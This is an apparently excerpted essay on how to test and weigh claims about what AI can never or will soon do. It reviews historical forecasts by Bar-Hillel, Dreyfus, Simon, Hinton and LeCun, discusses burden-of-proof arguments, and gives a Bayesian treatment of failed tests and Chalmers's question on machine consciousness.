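These complaints are sensible, but they are mostly about secrecy. The claim "This model found the proof without having seen it" could be shown false, because somebody might discover the proof in the training data. Outsiders can't search that data now, but they could if it were published. Anyone with the right expertise can already check whether the proof is correct, so the doubt is only about who or what deserves the credit.

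Some of this doubt would remain after publication. As Mossel notes, the training data may contain a discovery in a different formulation or another language, which would make it hard to find even with full access. That warning is fair, but a sceptic can abuse it by insisting that the idea must be in there somewhere, in some form. Like the claim about non-white swans, this can't be refuted by a failed search. A sceptic could make the claim testable by agreeing in advance on a set of new problems, a fixed copy of the model and a rule for what counts as an earlier version of the solution. Full publication would help, but a fair test may not require it.

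### Extracting a prediction from an argument

Some famous arguments about AI don't seem to predict anything. Armstrong and colleagues propose extracting a testable prediction from these arguments, or from the intuitions behind them. They recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that a test could refute, and warn against the debater's trick of broadening an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own.

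Armstrong and colleagues try to draw a testable prediction from Lucas's argument, based on Gödel's theorem, that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Lucas sets no limit on what a machine can do in practice, so it isn't clear how anyone could test his conclusion. But he seems to assume that self-referential sentences like Gödel's G cause trouble for machines, and from this they derive the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". This is much weaker than Lucas's claim, and it still needs a definition of "problem". A researcher could give people and models puzzles about sentences that refer to themselves, along with equally complicated puzzles about sentences that don't. The prediction would fail if self-reference lowered the models' scores no more than the people's.

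The prediction extracted from a claim can be weaker than it first appears. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out superhuman AI. As Armstrong and colleagues observe, it allows a program to outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever encounter.

Searle's Chinese room is a harder case, because he says explicitly that a program could behave just like a person and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from his 1980 paper and the intuitions behind it. One is that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI. Another is that the symbol-manipulating programs of Searle's time would not succeed, because their designers wrongly credited them with understanding. The remaining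 prediction follows from two premises:

1. Running a program doesn't produce understanding, but something made of brain-like components may understand.
2. It is harder to simulate understanding without having it.

If both premises are true, a team that uses brain-like components is more likely to build a machine that passes the Turing test than an otherwise equal team that writes programs for ordinary computers.

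Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2014 that it was too early to judge this prediction. Since then, language models running on ordinary chips have passed short versions of the Turing test. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because no project using brain-like components has been equally well funded. It is also unclear whether "brain-like" covers a neural network on an ordinary chip. If it does, the same result supports the prediction.

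Suppose the team with ordinary computers clearly wins a fair contest. At least one premise must then be false or badly misleading, but Searle can reject the second, which Armstrong and colleagues added. He never said that understanding would help a machine pass a test. Lucas could also reject the prediction about self-reference, since a machine that handles such puzzles well might still not be equivalent to a mind. In both cases, the failed prediction would count only against people who accept the extra assumption. A successful prediction wouldn't support the original argument much either, because models might do badly on self-referential puzzles only because such puzzles are rare in their training data.

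The method is still useful for finding what an argument doesn't rule out. Someone who cites Searle to argue that networks will never write good novels needs a premise like the second one, and has to defend it without relying on Searle.

### Claims about experience

Searle's defenders may object that a claim can be true or false even if no behavioural test could settle it. Someone who stubs a toe either feels pain or doesn't, and a perfect actor could behave the same way without feeling any. The same may hold for the claim "No network will ever feel pain".

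Popper would support them on this point. He used falsifiability to separate science from everything else, and he thought that unfalsifiable ideas could be meaningful and useful. He was criticising the positivists, who accepted a statement as meaningful only if experience could in principle verify it, and who dismissed the rest of philosophy as nonsense. Popper answered that if "meaningless" just means "not part of empirical science", then calling metaphysics meaningless is trivial, because most people already define metaphysics as non-empirical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also objected that the positivists' criterion is meaningless by its own standard, because nobody can verify it. Armstrong and colleagues, too, say that they focus on testable predictions by choice, and don't claim that other statements lack meaning.

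If no behaviour could show that a network feels pain, then no behaviour can show that it doesn't. Anyone who accepts this premise can't cite a chatbot's contradictions or clumsy jokes as evidence that it lacks feelings, or its moving description of grief as evidence that it has them. Both sides would need another kind of reason, such as a theory of which physical processes produce experience. Researchers could test such a theory on people, who can report what they feel, and then look for the same processes in machines. They would still have to assume that experience in a machine depends on the same processes as experience in a brain, which tests on people can't confirm.

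## How have past predictions of "never" and "soon" turned out?

A number of predictions about what machines would be able to do have already proved right or wrong, though waiting may never settle whether a network feels pain. People often misquote the famous predictions, so the exact wording matters. The forecasters' reasons matter too, because a forecaster can be wrong about the outcome but right about why the task was hard.

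### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagines a boy, little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader of English knows at once that this pen is a playpen and not a writing pen. Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation since 1951, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

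His reason was that readers know how big these things are. When colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He didn't think a bigger memory would be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right time.

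The 1960 paper also made a more cautious claim, that high-quality, fully automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he dropped the time limit. He now thought it quite certain that, even for scientific texts, the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He said it was premature at best to speculate about using machines that learn.

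The cautious claim held for decades, but the bolder one has failed. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the results of WMT, an annual competition in which annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in a human translation of the same text. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the human translation came second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. The rankings compare machines only with the translators the organisers happened to use, and annotators found errors in 19 to 87 per cent of the human segments, depending on the language pair. Better translators might still beat the machines, but machines now at least approach human quality.

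Machines no longer have much trouble with the pen either. In The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blogger asked Anthropic's model Claude what "pen" meant in Bar-Hillel's sentence. Claude chose an enclosure, because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The blogger suspected that the example was in the training data, so he made up other questions. When he asked about "what color is the king" and said the sentence might be a translation from German, Claude pointed out that German card players often call a suit a colour. Its answers to some other questions were less impressive, and it accepted some readings that he thought ungrammatical.

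Bar-Hillel's main reason holds up fairly well, since good translation does seem to need knowledge of the world or something that serves the same purpose. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply this knowledge themselves, when a network can learn much of it from text. His view was reasonable for the methods he knew, because learning machines were premature in 1962, but his claim covered every imaginable program.

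### Three forecasts about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The following year he and two colleagues said this would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

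Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these forecasts with the results by then. In 1960 the chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in machine translation, on which five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars. He was right about the programs of his day. Simon's chess forecast came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

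Dreyfus wrote in the present tense that "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", but people often say he claimed computers would never play good chess. According to Papert's hostile draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game alongside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

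That was a fair reply about the sentence, but Dreyfus had also made a prediction. He divided intelligent activities into four types and put chess in one of the two he thought digital computers couldn't handle. He said "significant developments" in those two would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only known example. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant. If it did, Dreyfus was already wrong. If it didn't, the limit lay somewhere beyond good tournament play, and Dreyfus couldn't say where. Deep Blue was a digital computer, so after 1997 the prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading.

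Dreyfus's argument rested on the number of possible continuations. By Papert's figures, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, gives about 730 million sequences in chess but only about 118,000 in checkers. Dreyfus thought people avoid searching all these sequences by sensing which part of the board matters, and he thought digital programs had no equivalent ability. Papert objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as the failure of all methods, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but that didn't limit how well a machine could play by other means.

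Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence, so both his prediction and his reason for it were wrong. Hofstadter accepted this and said he had once believed that chess required thought but now realised that it didn't, which let him keep his view of thought. In 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless, but in a 2023 interview he said that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he found them frightening.

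### "Within twenty years" and "within five years"

Simon's other well-known forecast was that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate the forecast, because Simon also wrote that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs.

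This context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing even though he is worse at it. Similarly, people could still have work even if machines could do every job, which is roughly what Simon described. His technical claim still failed, whether we count from 1960 or 1965.

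Muehlhauser has a better example of exaggeration in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quotes Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He reasoned that a network could gain far more experience than any doctor. But in May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His ten-year deadline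 is November 2026.

Hinton based his advice about a whole profession on a plausible forecast about one task. Networks do match radiologists on some narrow tasks, but radiologists also consult other doctors, talk to patients and deal with scans unlike any in a training set.

### Two claims about language models

Yann LeCun, who also helped develop modern neural networks, made an unusually clear prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it. He joked that even "GPT-5000" would fail. Within about a year, language models were correctly saying that the object would move. The podcast had put the example into words by then, but the models also handled variations on it. LeCun's premise was wrong because text implies a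 great deal about how objects behave without stating it.

His broader position doesn't depend on that example. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This may be true, but it is much harder to test than the claim about the table.

In December 2022, before GPT-4's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted, among other things, that it would still often make up plausible but false statements. OpenAI's report confirmed this three months later, and newer models still do it, though less often. Marcus blamed the lack of an explicit model of the world. That may be part of the cause, but Kalai and Vempala's theorem about birthdays gives a statistical reason unrelated to world models, so his prediction could be right even if his explanation is wrong.

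Marcus also predicted that nobody would be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs, such as databases. That prediction has held up less well, since developers now routinely connect language models to other software. He can still say that the results aren't reliable, because he didn't specify how many errors he would allow.

### A bet on five pictures

Early image generators were bad at giving objects the colors and positions a prompt described. Asked for a red ball on a blue box, they might draw a blue ball beside a red box. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that this would soon change. A reader called Vitor took the other side because he thought that following such instructions required a real model of the world, and that the problem was about as hard as solving AI in general.

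They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts.

Three months later Alexander claimed he had won the bet, based on pictures from Google's model Imagen. The pictures showed robots in place of people, because Google didn't let the model draw people, and some details were debatable. Vitor and other readers objected, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly before the deadline.

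Even terms this precise left room to disagree about whether a robot counts as a woman. But the deadline and the prompts stayed the same, so a better model could end the argument. The standard was also generous, since three correct pictures out of fifty would have been enough. Vitor was wrong about how soon a model would meet it, but the result doesn't refute his reason, because following the prompts may require something like a model of the world, and GPT-4o may have one.

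### Fourteen months

A low test score can also look like a limit on what AI can do. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the one problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

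The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores somewhat. But even if a similar share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 2025 models would still have missed most of the rest.

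It was nearly correct to say in July 2025 that AI couldn't solve such problems, but that stopped being true within two years. By contrast, about forty years passed between Simon's chess forecast and Deep Blue, and about sixty between Bar-Hillel's paper and machine translations that ranked above human ones. A low test score gives little indication of whether AI will succeed within two years or only after decades.

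### The predictions nobody quotes

We can't work out how often predictions that computers won't do something fail from a list of the failures, because the list leaves out the correct predictions. Someone who said in 1957 that no computer would be world chess champion by 1967 would have been right, but nobody would quote them today. Fifty famous failures would reflect badly on experts if they had made only a hundred such predictions, but not if they had made 5,000.

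In an earlier post, *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser noticed that scientists would agree that the future is very hard to predict and then state confidently that some technology was more than 50 years away. He compared them with Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. Muehlhauser guesses that Wright couldn't see how to solve the problem and mistook this ignorance for evidence that the problem was extremely hard. Not knowing how to solve a problem should make us consider both earlier and later dates.

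Muehlhauser at first accused the scientists he had spoken to of overconfidence. He withdrew the accusation after a reader asked how he could know this without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He still held that the scientists were inconsistent, which he could argue without such a count. Someone who claims to know almost nothing about when a technology will arrive can't also be sure that it won't arrive for 50 years.

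Surveys avoid part of the problem because they also record the dull answers. Muehlhauser's 2016 study describes a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said it would take longer. The last group was the largest, and it was right, since few people would say that such computers existed by 2022. The famous quotations from the period give the impression that nearly everyone in the field expected success within a generation.

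Many of the famous failures were also casual remarks, so they are weak evidence about how reliable careful reasoning is. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore looked for cases in which scientists had good grounds for pessimism and were still wrong. One of his few examples is Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Sun was tens of millions of years old, when it is about 4.6 billion. The calculation was reasonable given the energy sources physicists knew, which did not include nuclear fusion, and Kelvin did allow for the possibility of an unknown source. Yudkowsky admits that estimating the Sun's age isn't quite the same as doubting a technology.

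Theorists had good reasons to think that a flat crystal one atom thick would be unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a crystal of this kind made of carbon. The theory was correct for an ideal sheet of unlimited size, but a real, finite sheet resting on a support could survive. As with Minsky and Papert's theorems about single-layer networks, people had applied a correct result too widely.

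Enrico Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction are harder to classify. He called it a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10 per cent. Things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so his estimate may have been good, but "remote" was a bad choice of word because most people would take it to mean far less than that. Toby Ord and Yudkowsky both use cases like Fermi's to warn against relying on experts who say a technology is far away. The cases show that experts can sound dismissive shortly before a breakthrough, but a handful of striking stories can't show how common this is.

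Credentials wouldn't have helped much in choosing whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus's predictions with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that about ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. The organisers were leading experts, while Dreyfus was a philosopher who had no background in the field and insulted the people in it. Armstrong and colleagues say the Dartmouth prediction should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, yet "reality was completely opposite". That is true for the first few decades, but the comparison looks different over sixty years, because digital computers went on to do several things Dreyfus thought they couldn't.

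### What the failed denials had in common

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, Hofstadter and LeCun each concluded that a machine could never do a particular task without, respectively, an encyclopedia, a human player's sense of the board, general intelligence, and experience of physical objects. In each case, a machine either got what they thought it needed in a way they hadn't considered or succeeded without it. They reasoned much like the man Turing described who has seen only ugly, specialised machines, though their arguments were far better.

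The denials that held up were narrower than those that failed. Bar-Hillel was right about the foreseeable future, Dreyfus about the programs of the 1960s, and Marcus about false statements from GPT-4. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus based their correct and failed claims on the same insights, so the quality of the insights doesn't explain the difference. Claims failed when they covered all methods rather than known ones, or all time rather than the next few years.

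This pattern comes from a few famous cases, several of them famous because the prediction failed, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a new denial is to be wrong. It does suggest asking whether the reason for a denial would also apply to methods nobody has invented yet. Conservation of energy would still apply, but Bar-Hillel's reason applied only to machines whose knowledge people had to write down.

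## Who has to prove what?

Bar-Hillel could have told his critics to build a translating machine before calling one possible, and they could have told him to prove that nobody ever would. Each side would have been saying that the other had the burden of proof, which is the duty to give sufficient reasons or lose by default. People often argue about neural networks this way. The idea of a burden of proof comes from the courts, where someone has the authority to decide who carries it and what happens if they fail.

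### Courts have to reach a verdict

Cargile (1997) points out in *On the Burden of Proof* that the phrase originally referred to something a judge determined. The court accepted some claims as true, and the judge could assign one party the job of proving other claims. The judge or jury then decided whether that party had succeeded.

Lawyers usually divide the burden of proof into producing evidence and persuading the court. Suppose a tenant falls on the stairs and sues her landlord for leaving a step broken. If she offers no evidence that the step was broken, the judge can dismiss the case without hearing the landlord. If she offers some, the landlord replies, and she then has to persuade the court that her account is more likely than his. If the evidence is exactly balanced, she loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must meet a much higher standard and remove reasonable doubt.

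Courts need the burden of persuasion because they have to decide a case even when they can't tell who is right. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue that ordinary discussion is different, since people often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief. If Ben gives a network a 30 per cent chance of writing a prize-winning novel, he doesn't have to side with either view and can keep that estimate until he learns something new.

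Philosophers have tried to describe a burden of proof that works without a judge. Walton, in *Burden of Proof*, links it to people who have to act before they can know enough and so rely on what usually happens. Nicholas Rescher distinguished two duties in a debate. Whoever puts forward a thesis has to support it throughout, but the duty to reply passes to their opponent once they give decent reasons, and returns to them once the opponent answers. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, places Rescher among the philosophers who hold that some claims are presumptions, which need no support until somebody gives sufficient reasons against them.

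This is a sensible way to organise a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith defended a thesis in a book, Rapaport objected, and then it was their turn to answer him. But the exchange has no judge to end it, and if one side stops replying out of fatigue, we learn nothing about what machines can do.

### Rules of thumb

The most popular rule is that whoever asserts something has to prove it. Sceptics like this rule because enthusiasts make startling assertions. But "AI can never write a good novel" is an assertion too, and it means that every machine anyone ever builds, by any method, will fail. The rule exempts only people who say no more than "you haven't convinced me". Sceptics often start from that position and move to "never" without noticing that they now have something to prove. Enthusiasts do the same when they go from "we can't rule it out" to "it's coming".

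Another rule places the burden of proof on whoever departs from accepted opinion. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) describe how this can go wrong. In the early 1980s, doctors accepted that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterium in 1983, but a society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's study for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. The American National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

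Dare and Kingsbury think the profession put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory. They add that an established theory often seems to have a lighter burden only because its supporters did the work earlier. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine in one sentence because of all the experiments behind conservation of energy. The opinion that no machine will ever think is also old, but nobody has tested it in a comparable way.

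It is also hard to say which opinion about AI is the accepted one. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2007 that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's optimism. Fisher and Severini themselves describe the belief that advanced AI will transform society as prevalent among technical experts and the public. A rule that assigns the burden of proof according to accepted opinion would therefore have moved it from one side to the other between 2007 and 2025, whatever the evidence was.

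Negative claims need proof too. Some people exempt them, usually because they think nobody can prove a negative, but mathematicians do so regularly. For example, a few lines of algebra are enough to prove that no single artificial neuron can compute XOR. Exempting negative claims would also make the burden of proof depend on wording, since "no network will ever understand a joke" means the same as "every network will always fail to understand jokes", which sounds positive.

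The philosopher William Lycan proposed nearly the opposite rule, that anyone who calls something impossible must give an argument, unless it is obviously impossible. Landgrebe and Smith would have to give one under this rule, and they have. But the rule gives enthusiasts limited help, because it lets them presume only that something is possible, and they usually want to claim that it is likely.

### Russell's teapot

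In a 1952 article, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be nonsense to say that others therefore have no right to doubt it. Russell was writing about religion, but people now use the teapot against almost any claim they don't believe.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use Russell's teapot argument. A sceptic can compare machine understanding to the teapot, because nobody has ever detected it. An enthusiast can say the same about the special human ingredient that machines supposedly lack. If neither side will say what would count as detection, Russell's complaint applies to both.

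Russell's teapot analogy doesn't apply to claims that people can check. Nobody could see the teapot with any telescope, but a panel of judges can read a novel. The teapot also seems absurd for a reason unrelated to the burden of proof, which is that we have plenty of evidence against it. As the philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected, a teapot could only get there if somebody launched it, and we would probably have heard. But several of the world's richest companies are trying to build human-like AI. They may fail, but we have to estimate their chances from what we know about networks and brains.

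### Having reasons and giving them

Dare and Kingsbury think an uneven burden of proof makes sense mainly when something else matters more to people than the truth. When police in New Zealand illegally searched Chris Fowlie and found marijuana in his pocket, the judge refused to admit the evidence and dismissed the charge. The court did this to protect people from unlawful searches, and it didn't have to conclude that Fowlie had no marijuana. Safety can also justify an uneven burden. But when people only want to know what is true, the burden is "on all of us alike".

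They allow exceptions where an uneven burden helps bring out the truth. Tax authorities, for instance, usually make taxpayers prove their income, because taxpayers keep the records. The same reasoning suggests that a company that claims its model discovered a proof unaided should have to show that the proof wasn't in the training data, since nobody outside the company can inspect that data.

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster distinguish the duty to have enough evidence for what you believe from the duty to present it to other people, which people often confuse. If you remark that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody should ask you for evidence, but someone who denies it can expect to be asked why. The duty to present evidence falls more heavily on the person who denies it because this saves time, but both people still need good reasons for what they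 believe.

This seems right, and it resolves much of the dispute about AI. Ann doesn't have to defend her estimate of 2 per cent whenever someone mentions novels. But if she has no reasons for it, the fact that Carla spoke first doesn't make it reasonable.

Some philosophers would abandon the idea of a burden of proof outside institutions. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked how to tell which side has the burden, Heck (2013) answered, "The other guy has the burden of proof", and insisted that this was serious. Heck knew of no reasonable way to tell who should have it, and wasn't sure what was supposed to follow from having it. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by its consequences, and finds that none of them helps. He concludes that it is hard to see how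 philosophers can resolve many of their most important issues. Claims about what networks can do have better prospects of being resolved, because people can run tests.

### When a failed test is evidence

"Nobody has proved that networks can't do it" and "no network has been shown to do it" are both arguments from ignorance, which logic textbooks have traditionally listed as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook examples are weak but that other arguments of the same kind are good. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the hopeless argument "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", which can be convincing if somebody looked for them properly.

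Bayes' rule makes "looked properly" precise. Let h be the probability, before the test, that a network has some ability. Let n be the chance that the test detects the ability if it is there, and l the chance that the network fails the test if it isn't. After a failed test,

P(ability present) = h(1 − n) / [h(1 − n) + (1 − h)l]

Suppose h is 50 per cent and a network without the ability never passes, so l is 1. Imagine 100 such networks, 50 of which have the ability. A good test detects the ability 80 per cent of the time, so 40 of those 50 pass and 10 fail. The 50 networks without the ability also fail. Ten of the 60 failures are therefore by networks with the ability, so a network that fails still has a 17 per cent chance of having it. A poor test detects the ability only 20 per cent of the time, so 10 of the 50 pass and 40 fail. Now 40 of the 90 failures are by networks with the ability,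 and the chance is 44 per cent. Failing the good test should therefore change your estimate considerably, while failing the poor one should hardly change it.

Many failures on poor tests can add up. Seven independent failures on the poor test also bring the chance down to about 17 per cent. Running the same bad prompt seven times doesn't count, because those failures aren't independent.

In this example, passing the test would prove that a network has the ability, because no network without it can pass. On a real test, a network without the ability may pass because it has memorised the answers. If one in ten such networks passes the good test, a pass raises the chance that a network has the ability to 89 per cent, and a failure still lowers it to 18 per cent.

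The same calculation shows why today's failures are only weak evidence that AI will never do a task. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that some future network will do the task and that, if one eventually will, there is only a 5 per cent chance that a present network already can. When all the present networks fail, your estimate should fall from 50 per cent to about 49.

Enthusiasts who point out that nobody has proved a limit are using negative evidence too. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that a colleague called Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, you learn nothing from this, but if everybody has replied, you can expect to see him. Similarly, the strength of the enthusiasts' evidence depends on whether somebody would have proved the limit by now if it existed. For most human abilities, nobody would have,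 because nobody can define them precisely enough to prove anything about them. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence that networks will succeed.

The researchers also asked 72 students to rate how convincing arguments like these were. Even the form used in the ghost argument, from "not said to be absent" to "present", averaged 3.4 out of 10, and it got 6.2 when the source was a library catalogue. The ratings measure what students find convincing, which may not be correct, but they fit the theory that the form of the argument isn't the problem. Hahn and colleagues conclude that accusing someone of "shifting the burden of proof" merely labels an argument as weak. The accuser still has to explain why the missing evidence would probably have been missing anyway.

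### Why tests miss abilities

Testers need prompts, tools and sometimes further training to bring out a language model's abilities. They call this elicitation. If they do it badly, the model fails at tasks it could have done, and the detection rate in the formula is low. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, for example, GPT-4.5 passed for human twice as often with a persona as without one.

The software that connects a model to a test can also affect the model's score. Suppose a model has to solve a set of unfamiliar puzzles one move at a time. It might solve 60 per cent of them with the testers' standard software, and 95 per cent with another program that helps it keep track of its earlier moves.

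Someone who saw only the lower score might reasonably conclude that language models still can't solve some kinds of puzzle. The lower score would still be valid, because testers have to give all models the same software to compare them fairly. A sceptic could also say that the extra program did part of the work, which would be a fair point about the model alone. But a claim about what AI can do has to cover the model together with any software people can attach to it.

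Testers rarely know their detection rate, which is a serious weakness in applying the formula. They can estimate it by trying the same methods on networks known to have the ability. Without such an estimate, a failed attempt could mean 17 per cent or 44 per cent.

### Opposite verdicts

Meyer (2026), in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, argues that if AI tools show every sign of intelligence, the burden of proof is on people who say that the tools "do not understand". He doesn't count stupid mistakes as evidence against intelligence, because intelligent people make them too. Voltaire made fun of people who thought fossils were the remains of ancient animals, and Newton stuck a needle in his own eye. Meyer also rejects the objection that networks work differently from brains, since an Airbus flies without flapping its wings. He admits that he has "very strong signs, not a proof", and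 asks for a clear experiment in which humans succeed and the tools fail.

Meyer offers evidence, so he is entitled to ask for some in return. But his challenge may be too easy to meet. If researchers found a type of puzzle that every adult can solve and every current model fails, that should refute him by his standard, at least for current models. He could correctly reply that people fail at plenty of things and are still intelligent, but then no single experiment could meet his challenge. The difficulty is that he never defines "intelligent", and a commenter on his blog remarks on how much people have written about something nobody has defined.

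Fisher and Severini put the heavy burden of proof on people who expect AI to change society profoundly ("transformationalists") rather than on those who doubt it ("skeptics"). They say a transformationalist must argue for three claims to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon: that non-biological intelligence is feasible and we could recognise it, that history will go on working much as it has, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Those who call the transformation inevitable must be certain of all three. If the claims were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 34 per cent.

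That argument works well against people who say AGI is inevitable, but less well against those who say it is likely, because AGI doesn't need all three conditions. Engineers might still build it even if technology in general improved steadily or slowed down. Exponential growth matters more for Kurzweil's further prediction of runaway progress after AGI.

Skeptics also have to defend their forecasts. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, thinks most growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, although he said the figure was only notional. Internet use is now about 92 per cent. On the other side, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production in the early 1900s and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the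 latest. In its early stages, an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so anyone who picks one needs evidence, beyond the curve so far, about where the limit is.

Meyer's argument is compatible with Fisher and Severini's, because he discusses whether existing tools deserve to be called intelligent and they discuss what future tools will do to society.

### Chalmers asks for a feature

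Claims about consciousness need different treatment, because both sides may agree about everything a network does. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers asks people who deny that language models are conscious to name a feature X and give good reasons to think that language models lack X and that anything without X probably isn't conscious. He asks people who think language models are conscious to name a feature and give good reasons to think that language models have it and that anything with it is probably conscious.

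Deniers have suggested that consciousness requires biology, senses, a body, or internal feedback loops, among other things. A feature like memory or vision is risky to choose, because developers could soon add it. Biology is safer but much harder to defend as a requirement. Roger Penrose, whom Meyer criticises for saying that AI lacks consciousness, can answer Chalmers because he thinks consciousness depends on a brain process that no computer can carry out. Computers lack that process by definition, so he has to show that consciousness requires it. His main reason is the argument from Gödel's theorem, which fails unless mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent.

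People who believe AI models are conscious tend to cite the models' reports of feelings or their skill in conversation. But models learn from text by people who describe their feelings, so they would probably produce such reports whether or not they had feelings. Chalmers put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10 per cent. He put the chance of conscious successors with more human-like features within a decade at 20 per cent or more.

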